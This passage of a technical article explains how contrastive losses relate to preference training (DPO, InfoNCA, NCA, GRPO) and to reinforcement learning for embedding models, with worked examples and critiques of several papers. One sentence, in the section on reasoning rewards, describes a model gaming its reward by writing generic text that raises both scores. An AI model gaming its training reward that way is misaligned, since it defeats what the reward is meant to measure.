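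The first step divides the numerator and denominator by $e^{s(x,y_+)}$. If the score is a reward, $y_+$ is the chosen response and $y_-$ is the rejected one, the result is the Bradley–Terry loss. Cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, divided by a temperature of 0.1, give scores of 8 and 5 and a loss of about 0.05. Rewards of 8 for the chosen response and 5 for the rejected one give the same loss.

Adding the same amount to all the scores for one prompt also leaves both losses unchanged. This does no harm in RLHF, because *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions that differ only by such an amount predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy.

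To see what the score learns, take two texts, $a$ and $b$. In some training examples for $x$, $a$ is the positive and $b$ the negative, and in others it is the other way round. The loss is lowest when

$$e^{s(x,a)-s(x,b)}=\frac{p(a\text{ positive},\,b\text{ negative}\mid x)}{p(b\text{ positive},\,a\text{ negative}\mid x)}$$

In contrastive pretraining, the positive is a true partner of $x$ and the negative is random text, so the right-hand side becomes

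$$\frac{p(a\mid x)\,/\,p(a)}{p(b\mid x)\,/\,p(b)}$$

In preference training, the positive is the response that people chose and the negative is the one they rejected. How often the two responses were compared cancels out, which leaves

$$\frac{P(a\succ b\mid x)}{P(b\succ a\mid x)}$$

Both losses therefore estimate a ratio of densities. Contrastive pretraining compares matched text with random text, and preference training compares chosen responses with rejected ones. For the printer question, the first ratio is 1.5 times as high for "Same problem here" as for the correct explanation, while the second is 9 times as high for the explanation. A model trained with the same loss could learn either ratio, depending on the data.

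The contrastive ratio always splits into one score per text, but people's choices may not fit such scores. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can match all three preferences. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that such cycles don't occur.

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) treats the reward as the logarithm of an "implicit preference distribution" over texts. On this view, annotators choose each of two responses in proportion to its probability under that distribution, and training a reward model estimates the distribution. However, annotators may not choose this way, and the distribution may not be a good policy. One reason for doubt is that longer texts naturally have lower probabilities, since each is a product of more factors below one, yet people's choices in real datasets slightly favour longer responses.

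### From the RLHF optimum to DPO

A reward model is a network, separate from the language model, that scores responses. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to compute the score from the language model's own probabilities instead, so training the score also trains the language model.

They start from the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

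$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The earlier example with three responses confirms this. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gave response C 3.43 times its reference probability and response B 1.26 times. Their logarithms, 1.23 and 0.23, differ by 1, as do the rewards of 2 and 1.

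The last step puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ is the policy's implicit reward. A developer can compute it by running $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on a stored response, so training needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples from the policy.

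The gradient resembles that of InfoNCE. For one pair it is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

DPO raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight, which is largest when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO, and matched or improved on it in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

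The constant $\beta$ acts as the inverse of the temperature, so a common value of 0.1 corresponds to a temperature of 10. Embedding models need much lower temperatures because cosine similarities, unlike log probability ratios, are limited to the range from −1 to 1.

A small $\beta$ can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write the optimum of DPO without any reward:

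$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often and 60 per cent of people prefer the first. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the first response 1.5 times as often as the second. At $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

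This formula also makes DPO one of a family of methods for estimating ratios. Kim and colleagues derive other losses that have the same optimum but weight each pair differently. The choice of loss still matters because training rarely reaches the optimum.

### More than two responses

DPO's derivation starts from reinforcement learning. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss from contrastive learning. Its method, InfoNCA, uses $K$ responses to a prompt, each with a numerical reward $r_i$, such as a grade from GPT-4.

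They imagine that one of the responses came from the ideal policy, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\alpha}$, and that the others came from the reference model. The task is to find the response that came from the ideal policy. By the same reasoning as for InfoNCE, the probability that it is response $i$ is proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$. Training makes the policy's implicit rewards $\hat r_i$ reproduce these probabilities:

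$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}$$

The reward temperature $\alpha$ sets how much target probability the lower-scoring responses receive. If three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, their target probabilities at $\alpha=1$ are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. At $\alpha=0.1$, the best response gets more than 0.9999.

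As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the best response gets all the credit. With two responses, only the term for the better one is left, and it is the DPO loss:

$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_l}}=-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$$

DPO is thus a limiting case of InfoNCA that ignores how much better the winning response was. If the same response always wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, so no finite gap minimises it. When raters disagree, the best gap under the Bradley–Terry model is finite. For example, a response that wins 60 per cent of comparisons should lead by ln 1.5, or about 0.4.

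Using all the rewards brought modest gains. On MT-Bench, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.63 out of 10 with InfoNCA and 7.34 with DPO. InfoNCA won 56.9 per cent of direct comparisons with DPO. But a version of DPO with three times as many pairs won 58.1 per cent, so at least some of the benefit may come from using more of the responses.

### Chosen responses that become less likely

A loss that depends only on a difference can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. The table compares two policies after training on one pair with $\beta=0.1$.

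| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Chosen response's probability compared with the reference | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.65 times | 0.644 |
| Policy 2 | −1 | −3 | 0.37 times | 0.598 |

Policy 2 produces the preferred response only about a third as often as the reference model does, but it has the lower loss because the probability of the rejected response has fallen even further. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which nobody has judged.

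*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses also fall in practice, when Mistral-7B is trained with DPO. It connects this with effects that earlier studies called "likelihood displacement", "gradient entanglement" and the "squeezing effect".

Their explanation is that both responses share the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the weights that the loss gives to raising the first and lowering the second. A small update then changes the two log-probabilities at the rates

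$$d_w\lVert g_w\rVert^2-d_l\,(g_w\cdot g_l)\qquad\text{and}\qquad d_w\,(g_w\cdot g_l)-d_l\lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

The gradients usually point in similar directions, so lowering the probability of one response also lowers the other's. DPO gives both gradients the same weight. Suppose the chosen response's gradient $g_w$ has length 1, the rejected response's gradient $g_l$ has length 2, and their cosine is 0.8. With both weights at 1, the chosen response changes at a rate of −0.6 and the rejected one at −2.4. Doubling the chosen response's weight $d_w$ changes the rates to +0.4 and −0.8, so only the rejected response falls. In this example, any ratio of $d_w$ to the rejected response's weight between 1.6 and 2.5 keeps the chosen response from falling and the rejected one from rising. Chen, Wu and colleagues' reward calibration adjusts the weights during training to bring their ratio into such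 a range, and it improved benchmark results in several settings.

However, a drop in the chosen response's probability isn't always a fault. In the example with responses A, B and C, B beats A, but at $\beta=0.5$ the optimal policy lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.27 because C is better than both. A chosen response should become less likely when it is only the better of two poor ones. The danger is that DPO doesn't distinguish between losing that probability to a response like C and losing it to nonsense.

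Chen, He and colleagues' second method, NCA, addresses this by judging each response separately. It trains the policy to tell whether a single response came from the ideal policy or from the reference model. For a preference pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

If both of Policy 1's log-ratios dropped by 10, its DPO loss would stay at 0.644, but its NCA loss would rise from 1.36 to 1.59. A fall in log-ratios doesn't always raise the NCA loss, since Policy 2 has a slightly lower NCA loss than Policy 1, at 1.34. In experiments by Chen, He and colleagues, however, NCA kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely and clearly outperformed DPO on mathematics and coding.

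### RLHF as a bound on mutual information

In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF as a whole, not only its reward-model loss, is contrastive learning that maximises a lower bound on mutual information. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper as *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF*.

The argument imagines one model that writes responses like those people choose and another that writes responses like those they reject. Both are reweighted versions of the reference model. Training should increase the policy's mutual information with the first model and reduce it with the second. To estimate mutual information, Lv and colleagues use the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which holds for any scoring function $T$:

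$$I(Y;Z)\geq\mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

The first average is over matched pairs of $Y$ and $Z$, and the second is over pairs drawn independently. Lv and colleagues estimate the second from one chosen and one rejected response, which turns the bound into $\log\sigma(T_w-T_l)$. Maximising this is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss if $T$ is a reward model, and gives DPO if $T$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model.

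The result has the right form, but several steps on the way are loose:

- The final expression can't measure mutual information. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, and mutual information is never below zero, so the bound would hold whatever the policy did. The InfoNCE bound of van den Oord and colleagues adds $\log N$, which would raise the ceiling to 0.69 for two candidates. The missing constant has no effect on training.
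- The rejected response answers the same prompt as the chosen one. Mutual information between prompts and responses would require a comparison with responses to prompts in general.
- The best scoring function would need extra model evaluations and can be numerically unstable, so Lv and colleagues restrict $T$ to the log-ratio of the policy to the chosen-response model. This makes the bound looser.
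- They then swap in the reference model, on the grounds that the two log-ratios are proportional. The constant of proportionality is $1-\alpha\beta$, where $\alpha$ now stands for how strongly the chosen-response model follows the reward. In the RLHF optimum $\alpha$ is $1/\beta$, which makes the constant zero.
- To reach the objective of RLHF's reinforcement learning stage, they replace the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms. The error is small only while the ratio between the policy and the chosen-response model hardly varies.

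The link between the reinforcement learning stage and mutual information depends on these steps, so it is better seen as an analogy than a proof. The link between DPO and contrastive learning follows from the two-candidate form of InfoNCE without them.

Lv and colleagues also propose a new loss, Mutual Information Optimisation (MIO), based on a different estimate of mutual information. When they write it out with $\beta$, it matches the pairwise NCA loss term for term. They nevertheless list the two as separate methods in their results table, where the model trained with MIO solves 40.2 per cent of GSM8K's school mathematics problems and the one trained with NCA solves 37.7 per cent. The difference in scores must come from the settings or from chance. MIO came first on five of the eight benchmarks, in two cases by only 0.03 points.

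Lv and colleagues also claim that RLHF can't give a model abilities that its base model lacks. They count a model as able to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a non-zero probability. The ideal policy only reweights the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

The logic is sound, but the case it covers hardly ever occurs, because a language model gives every token a probability above zero. It turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, the same exponential formula that InfoNCE uses. By this definition, even an untrained network that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have the capacity to answer any question, although it would give a particular correct answer of 20 tokens a probability of about $10^{-94}$.

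A model's success rate over a realistic number of attempts is more informative. If it gives the right answer once in a million tries, 100 attempts will almost certainly fail. In the formula for the optimum, a reward of 1 for the right answer at $\beta=0.05$ multiplies its weight by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and raises its probability to 99.8 per cent. Most users would call that a new ability. The main obstacle is that the policy has to produce the answer before it can earn the reward, which would take about a million samples on average. This may also explain why Yue and others found in 2025 that models trained with RLVR mostly reasoned in ways that their base models could already produce, a result that Lv and colleagues cite in support.

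### Scores, samples and the reference model

Reinforcement learning also contrasts better responses with worse ones. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives the simplest form of this calculation, the response's reward minus the average. If two of eight responses are correct and earn 1 point each, the correct ones get +0.75 and the others −0.25. *SPS* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO objective amounts to raising the average probability of correct responses and lowering that of incorrect ones. The difference is scaled by how much the rewards vary, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every response is wrong.

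The table compares the four uses of contrast.

| Training | What the score is | Positive and negative | Where the texts come from | Reference model in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pretraining | The cosine of two embeddings | A matched text and other texts in the batch | Existing text | No |
| Reward model | One number for a prompt and response read together | Chosen and rejected responses | Usually a language model, before this training | No |
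| DPO | The log-ratio of the policy to the reference | Chosen and rejected responses | Usually a language model, before this training | Yes, inside the score |
| GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards | The policy's own probability | Correct and incorrect responses | The current policy | Usually, through a KL penalty |

The choice of score makes the greatest practical difference. Raising a cosine moves two vectors closer together, while raising a response's log-probability makes its tokens more likely on average and so changes what the model writes. A reward model lies between the two because it learns what people prefer but affects the generated text only through a policy.

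Where the responses come from also affects what a model can learn. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues' procedure samples them from the reference model, but developers often reuse public datasets of responses from other models. If DPO shifts probability to strange responses outside these pairs, the loss doesn't measure that shift. In RLHF with PPO, the policy would start to generate such responses, so the reward model would score them and the KL penalty would apply to them.

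Two methods bring DPO's pairs closer to what the policy would write. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) argues that the pairs should ideally come from the optimal policy, and uses a reward model to select responses that approximate such samples. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats rejected responses as samples for estimating a normalising constant like $Z(x)$. The exact calculation would average over responses that the current policy is likely to write, so the most useful rejected responses are those that still have a high probability under that policy.

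Chen, Liu and colleagues' method selects hard negatives, as in contrastive training, from several stored responses and updates its selection as the policy changes. It did better than earlier methods on standard benchmarks, and a version that generates new responses during training did better still.

The reference model has no counterpart in contrastive pretraining. Developers often start from a pretrained network, but InfoNCE doesn't penalise moving away from it. DPO measures every change from the reference model, and Kim and colleagues' formula shows that the reference still influences the final probabilities. But this influence acts on the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so it doesn't stop both responses from becoming less likely.

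### Preference pairs without human labels

Developers don't always need people to choose between responses. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, created preference pairs automatically for LLaVA-1.5, a language model that can also take images as input. Their method, SeVa, works in three steps:

1. The model answers a question about an image.
2. A program distorts the image, for example by adding noise, and the model answers the same question again.
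3. If the answers differ, the first becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO.

This produced about 8,000 pairs from 16,000 images with questions. On MM-Vet, a test of varied skills with images, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 30.5 to 37.2 and the 13-billion-parameter model from 35.4 to 41.0. Scores on LLaVA-Bench, which includes complex reasoning about images, rose by about 9 points for both models. Results on the other tests changed much less, and the smaller model's score on GQA, a test of questions about images, fell from 62.0 to 60.7.

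Moderate noise gave a score of 37.2, heavy noise gave 34.6, and flipping the image gave 33.7. Zhu and colleagues conclude that hard negatives work best.

The SeVa paper also compares the DPO loss with InfoNCE and finds that they differ mainly in the choice of negatives. In contrastive training on images, a picture and its distorted copy form a positive pair, because the network should recognise both as the same thing. SeVa can use the same distortions, and its loss has the same form, but it treats the model's answer to the distorted copy as the negative.

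The preference in SeVa comes from the researchers' assumption that a model answers better when it sees the image clearly. This is usually true, so the pairs can teach a model to read a sign correctly or to stop describing objects that aren't there. They carry no information about whether a user prefers a short or a detailed answer, because distorting the image doesn't make an answer worse in that respect.

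## What happens when one model gets both kinds of training

Contrastive pretraining and preference training use similar losses and often start from the same language models, so developers can apply both to one network. Reinforcement learning before contrastive training seems to make little difference to the finished embedding model, but training a chat model contrastively can destroy its ability to answer questions. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to improve embeddings and contrastive losses to improve reward models.

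### Contrastive training after reinforcement learning

Chan and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They took four language models and a version of each that had gone through RLVR, then turned all eight into embedding models with the same recipe. The recipe used 1.6 million examples from 11 datasets, with three hard negatives per query and a temperature of 0.02. For contrast, they added a pair of models that differed by SFT.

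The table shows how much higher or lower the post-trained version scored, averaged over three training runs. BRIGHT is the set of searches that require reasoning.

| Starting model | Further training | Multilingual MTEB | Code MTEB | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RLVR | +0.02 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RLVR | −0.19 | −0.26 | +0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR | +0.06 | +0.40 | +0.45 |
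| Qwen3-4B | RLVR | −0.06 | +0.67 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | SFT | −12.03 | +0.99 | +0.65 |

The RLVR pairs performed almost identically, though Chan and colleagues' description, "statistically identically", is slightly too strong. The gaps had standard deviations of only 0.02 to 0.09 across runs, so a gain of 0.67 on code is probably real. But it is small next to scores of about 64, and some of the gaps are gains while others are losses. The SFT pair lost 12 points on multilingual tasks and gained a little on the other two benchmarks.

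To explain this, the team compared the models' internal vectors at three levels, using a different SFT pair and the DeepSeek pair from the table, whose RLVR was unusually long. The first level is the coordinates. Procrustes finds the orthogonal matrix $O$ that best maps one model's vectors onto the other's, and the following score measures how close that map is to matching coordinates one to one:

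$$H_{\text{inv}}=1-\frac{\bar E}{\log D},\qquad E_i=-\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

Here $D$ is the number of coordinates, $p_{ij}$ is the square of the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $O$, and $\bar E$ is the average of $E_i$ over all rows. The squares in each row add up to 1. With four coordinates, a row scores 1 if it matches a single coordinate, 0.5 if it is split equally between two, and 0 if it is spread equally over all four.

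The second level is geometry, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. One measure is neighbour overlap, defined here as the number of neighbours that appear in both models' lists divided by the number that appear in at least one.

| Pair | Coordinate score | Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, before contrastive training | 0.108 | 0.068 |
| SFT, after | 0.142 | 0.068 |
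| RLVR, before contrastive training | 0.161 | 0.484 |
| RLVR, after | 0.863 | 0.474 |

An overlap of 0.484 means the two models share six or seven of their ten neighbours, while 0.068 means they share about one. RLVR therefore changed which items are close together, and contrastive training did not reverse this. The global arrangement, measured by CKA, stayed very similar under RLVR and changed much more under SFT. High CKA scores can arise by chance, but the SFT pair's lower scores suggest that chance does not fully explain the high scores under RLVR.

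At the third level, the linear readout, the team trained a simple classifier to recognise the topics of news articles from one model's vectors, then applied it unchanged to the other model's. The classifier transferred better within the RLVR pair than within the SFT pair, and it still transferred well after contrastive training.

Chan and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly changes the paths a model takes through an existing space, not the space itself. The geometry and readout results support this, but the evidence on coordinates is mixed. The researchers describe the map for the long RLVR run as nearly one-to-one even before contrastive training, yet its score of 0.161 is close to the SFT pair's. Six other RLVR pairs scored from 0.44 to 0.99. Contrastive training realigned the DeepSeek pair's coordinates, mostly within the first 200 of 782 steps.

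The benchmark results cover only models of up to 4 billion parameters, and they include one SFT pair and no RLHF models. A reward for correct mathematics may affect a model's vectors differently from a reward for a considerate tone. The closest case to RLHF in the analysis is a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on chat data. It had a coordinate score of 0.63, but the team did not turn it into an embedding model. The results therefore give reason to doubt that reinforcement learning automatically improves embeddings, but they provide little evidence about RLHF in particular.

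### Contrastive training after chat training

The reverse order does much more damage. In *GRACE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models with InfoNCE, then tested them on ordinary questions. Qwen3-4B solved 76 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems before this training and none afterwards. All four models also scored zero on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on HumanEval, a test of programming. Their averages over six tests, which had ranged from 29 to 61, fell to about 8.

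MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so even guessing should earn some points. The zeros therefore suggest that the models no longer produced usable answers, not necessarily that they had lost their knowledge. A simple explanation is that InfoNCE scores only the embeddings, so nothing in the loss keeps the internal vectors suitable for predicting the next token.

One solution is to train for both tasks at once. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) does this with GritLM, which keeps its language-modelling head and uses one set of parameters in two ways. For an embedding, each token can draw on the words on both sides, and the model averages the final vectors. For generation, it works from left to right as usual. The training loss combines a contrastive part and a next-token part:

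$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{emb}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\lambda_{\text{gen}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}$$

where the two weights set the balance between the tasks. GritLM thus keeps the ability to write, at the cost of needing both kinds of data and separate computation for each loss. The two parts can use different batch sizes, which helps because contrastive training benefits from many negatives and generation doesn't need them. Developers also have to decide how to average the next-token loss, since this affects whether the model tends to write short or long answers.

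GritLM learns to follow instructions through the next-token loss on examples of instructions and responses. This is instruction tuning, not RLHF, and any preferences the model learns from it come from the choice of responses. LLM2Vec-Gen avoids the conflict differently, by leaving the chat model's own parameters unchanged.

### Writing before embedding

Sun and colleagues' own method keeps the model's ability to generate text and uses it to make embeddings. GRACE first has the model write a rationale, a short analysis of the text. It then averages the internal vectors for the text and the rationale to get the embedding. The main reward for a rationale about the right document $d^+$ is

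$$R=\text{sim}(q,d^+)-\sum_m\text{sim}(q,d_m^-)$$

where $q$ is the query and the $d_m^-$ are wrong documents. Other terms reward consistency between rationales for the same document and penalise similarity to hard negatives. The model writes several rationales for each right document, and a method based on GRPO makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

The table gives average scores on 56 MTEB tasks.

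| Model | No training | Prompted to write a rationale | Contrastive training | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.3 | 32.9 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 39.3 | 41.5 | 47.4 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.5 | 46.9 | 54.3 | 56.6 |

GRACE also left the models' average on the general tests within half a point of where it started, which is its clearest advantage over plain contrastive training. Its lead on MTEB is harder to interpret, because the contrastively trained models wrote no rationales. Writing rationales raised the untrained models' scores by 1.4 to 2.6 points, about as much as GRACE's lead of 1.1 to 2.6, so the lead may come partly from the rationales rather than reinforcement learning. Rationales also make embedding much slower, since generating them takes most of the time.

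The reward is less contrastive than it looks, because the similarities to wrong documents cancel out. The query and the wrong documents each get only one rationale, so the similarities between them are the same for every rationale in the group. Suppose two rationales bring the right document's similarity to 0.8 and 0.9, and the similarities to wrong documents add up to 0.7. The rewards are 0.1 and 0.2, and subtracting their average leaves −0.05 and +0.05. The result would be the same if the similarities to wrong documents added up to 0.3. By these formulas, the penalty for hard negatives cancels out too. But Sun and colleagues found that the penalty's weight affected the results, so their program may calculate the penalty differently.

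*Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) avoids this cancellation by having the model reason about the query, so the similarity to the wrong document changes with each piece of reasoning. The reward is the right document's score minus the wrong one's. This prevents one kind of reward hacking, in which the model writes generic text that raises both scores equally. If such text raises the scores from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.5, the reward stays at 0.2.

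The method also penalises the squared distance between the current model's embeddings and those of a reference model for the same query and reasoning. This penalty resembles the KL term in RLHF, but it limits how far the embeddings move instead of how much the response probabilities change.

Gui and Cheng (2025), in *Search-R3*, reward reasoning for its effect on actual search results. The first stage teaches a chat model to end its reply with a special token, whose internal vector serves as the embedding. The loss combines SFT, a KL penalty, InfoNCE and a further loss that keeps the right document closer than the wrong one by a set margin. In the second stage, the model writes 16 analyses of each query, and GRPO favours those that lead to better searches. A reply without the special token earns −1. Otherwise the reward is

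$$R=\cos(q,d^+)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{P_k-0.5\,N_k}{1+\log k}$$

where $P_k$ is 1 if the right document is at rank $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if a known wrong one is there, and both are otherwise 0. Suppose the cosine is 0.8. With the right document first and the wrong one third, the reward is 0.61. With the wrong one first and the right one second, it is 0.07.

Search-R3 scores results with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Reasoning raised the smaller model's score on SciFact, a test of finding evidence for scientific claims, from 0.624 to 0.672. It made almost no difference on a code-search test, where the two scores were 0.580 and 0.581.

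These figures compare the finished model with and without reasoning, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Gui and Cheng show that effect by reporting rewards before and after the second stage. The average reward was −0.39 before it, and 69 per cent of replies scored above 0.5 after it. Some of this rise may reflect the model learning to include the special token.

Reasoning can also make a search worse. For one query, about which health care system gives all residents equal access, the model mentioned Singapore in its reasoning. The search then ranked a passage about Singapore, Ireland and Israel above the definition of universal health care, which the benchmark counted as correct. A reader might well prefer the passage with examples, but the training reward doesn't include readers' judgements.

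### When penalties damage the space

Recomputing millions or billions of document vectors after each update is often impractical for search companies. In *Learning from What You Retrieve*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained only the part of a shopping search system that embeds queries. The system retrieves 100 products for each query, and a slower model, called a reranker, scores each product against the query to provide the rewards.

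The method turns the similarities $s_i$ between the query and the products into probabilities $P_i$, with the same exponential formula as InfoNCE. Each product's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the average for the list, divided by the standard deviation. Ordinary policy-gradient training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}=-\sum_i A_i\log P_i$$

which raises the probability of products with above-average rewards and lowers that of the others. Positive-advantage-only training (PAO) drops every term with a negative advantage and adds a KL penalty.

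The contrastively trained starting model had an nDCG@5 of 0.700 on 50,000 test queries. Ordinary policy-gradient training lowered it to 0.564, while PAO raised it to 0.790. The KL penalty doesn't explain the whole difference. Without it, the PAO-trained model still placed 81 per cent of the right products in the top five, compared with 79 per cent for the starting model and 65 per cent after ordinary policy-gradient training. The best penalty strength raised PAO's figure to 86 per cent.

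Wei and colleagues argue that pushing a query away from poor products can send it into a region with no meaningful products nearby. Their plots show that ordinary training scattered queries that had formed compact groups. However, PAO also pushes queries away from products. For a single product with a positive advantage, its loss is InfoNCE multiplied by $A_i$, with the other retrieved products as the negatives.

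A case with two products suggests another explanation. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be their vectors and let their advantages be +1 and −1. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the two losses move the query's vector in the directions

$$\text{all terms: }\;\frac{1}{\tau}(d_1-d_2),\qquad\text{PAO: }\;\frac{1-P_1}{\tau}(d_1-d_2)$$

With two products, PAO's step and the ordinary step point in the same direction. But PAO's step shrinks as the better product's probability $P_1$ approaches 1, while the ordinary step doesn't, because the reranker's scores for the two products don't depend on the query's vector. Ordinary training would therefore keep changing that vector after the ranking was right. Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar problem in DPO when they removed the weighting that fades for correctly ranked pairs. With more than two products, the steps can also differ in direction, so the cause of the damage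 remains uncertain.

PAO gained less on the public MS MARCO test, where it raised nDCG@5 from 0.253 to 0.274. Training the model to directly copy the reranker's scores gave 0.273. Wei and colleagues warn that if the reranker favours click-bait, PAO will train the search system to retrieve it.

### Embeddings as actions

RELER, a method published in October 2026, applies reinforcement learning to the embeddings themselves. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space*, compare the problem it addresses with the one behind RLHF. Next-token prediction doesn't directly optimise what people want from a response, and InfoNCE doesn't directly optimise the order of search results. An embedding model normally returns the same vector every time, so it has nothing to explore. RELER supplies the variation by drawing random vectors $e$ around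 the model's output $h$, with probability density

$$\pi(e\mid x)\propto e^{\kappa\,h\cdot e}$$

on the sphere of vectors with length one. A larger $\kappa$ keeps the samples closer to $h$. A training step works as follows:

1. The program draws 64 vectors for the query and 64 for each of up to 20 candidate documents.
2. It tries every query vector with every set of document vectors, which gives 4,096 rankings without running the network again.
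3. It scores each ranking by nDCG@10 and by the share of document pairs in the right order.
4. It moves the model's outputs towards the vectors that did better than the others.

Most of the random variation has no effect on the ranking. If a query vector has 1,000 entries and there are 20 candidates, the scores depend on at most 20 directions, and variation in the rest only adds noise. RELER uses a projection to remove that noise from the update, which reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of several hundred. Trained models still return a single fixed vector.

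Liu and colleagues trained existing embedding models on fewer than 5,000 queries. The grades came from a language model's ranking of the candidates by relevance. The table shows average nDCG@10 on BRIGHT, multiplied by 100. LambdaLoss is an older ranking loss that uses the same grades as RELER.

| Model | Before | LambdaLoss | InfoNCE | RELER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 14.5 |
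| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 15.1 | 19.4 | 22.6 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 18.7 | 25.0 | 30.1 | 30.5 |

RELER scored highest on every model, and also when GPT-4 had expanded the queries with its own reasoning. For the two Qwen models, InfoNCE alone produced most of the improvement on the same queries. RELER's 0.4-point lead on the largest model is smaller than its standard deviation of 0.55 across three runs. Results also varied by subject. With RELER, BGE-M3's score rose from 9.5 to 22.9 on biology but fell from 15.8 to 4.9 on LeetCode programming problems.

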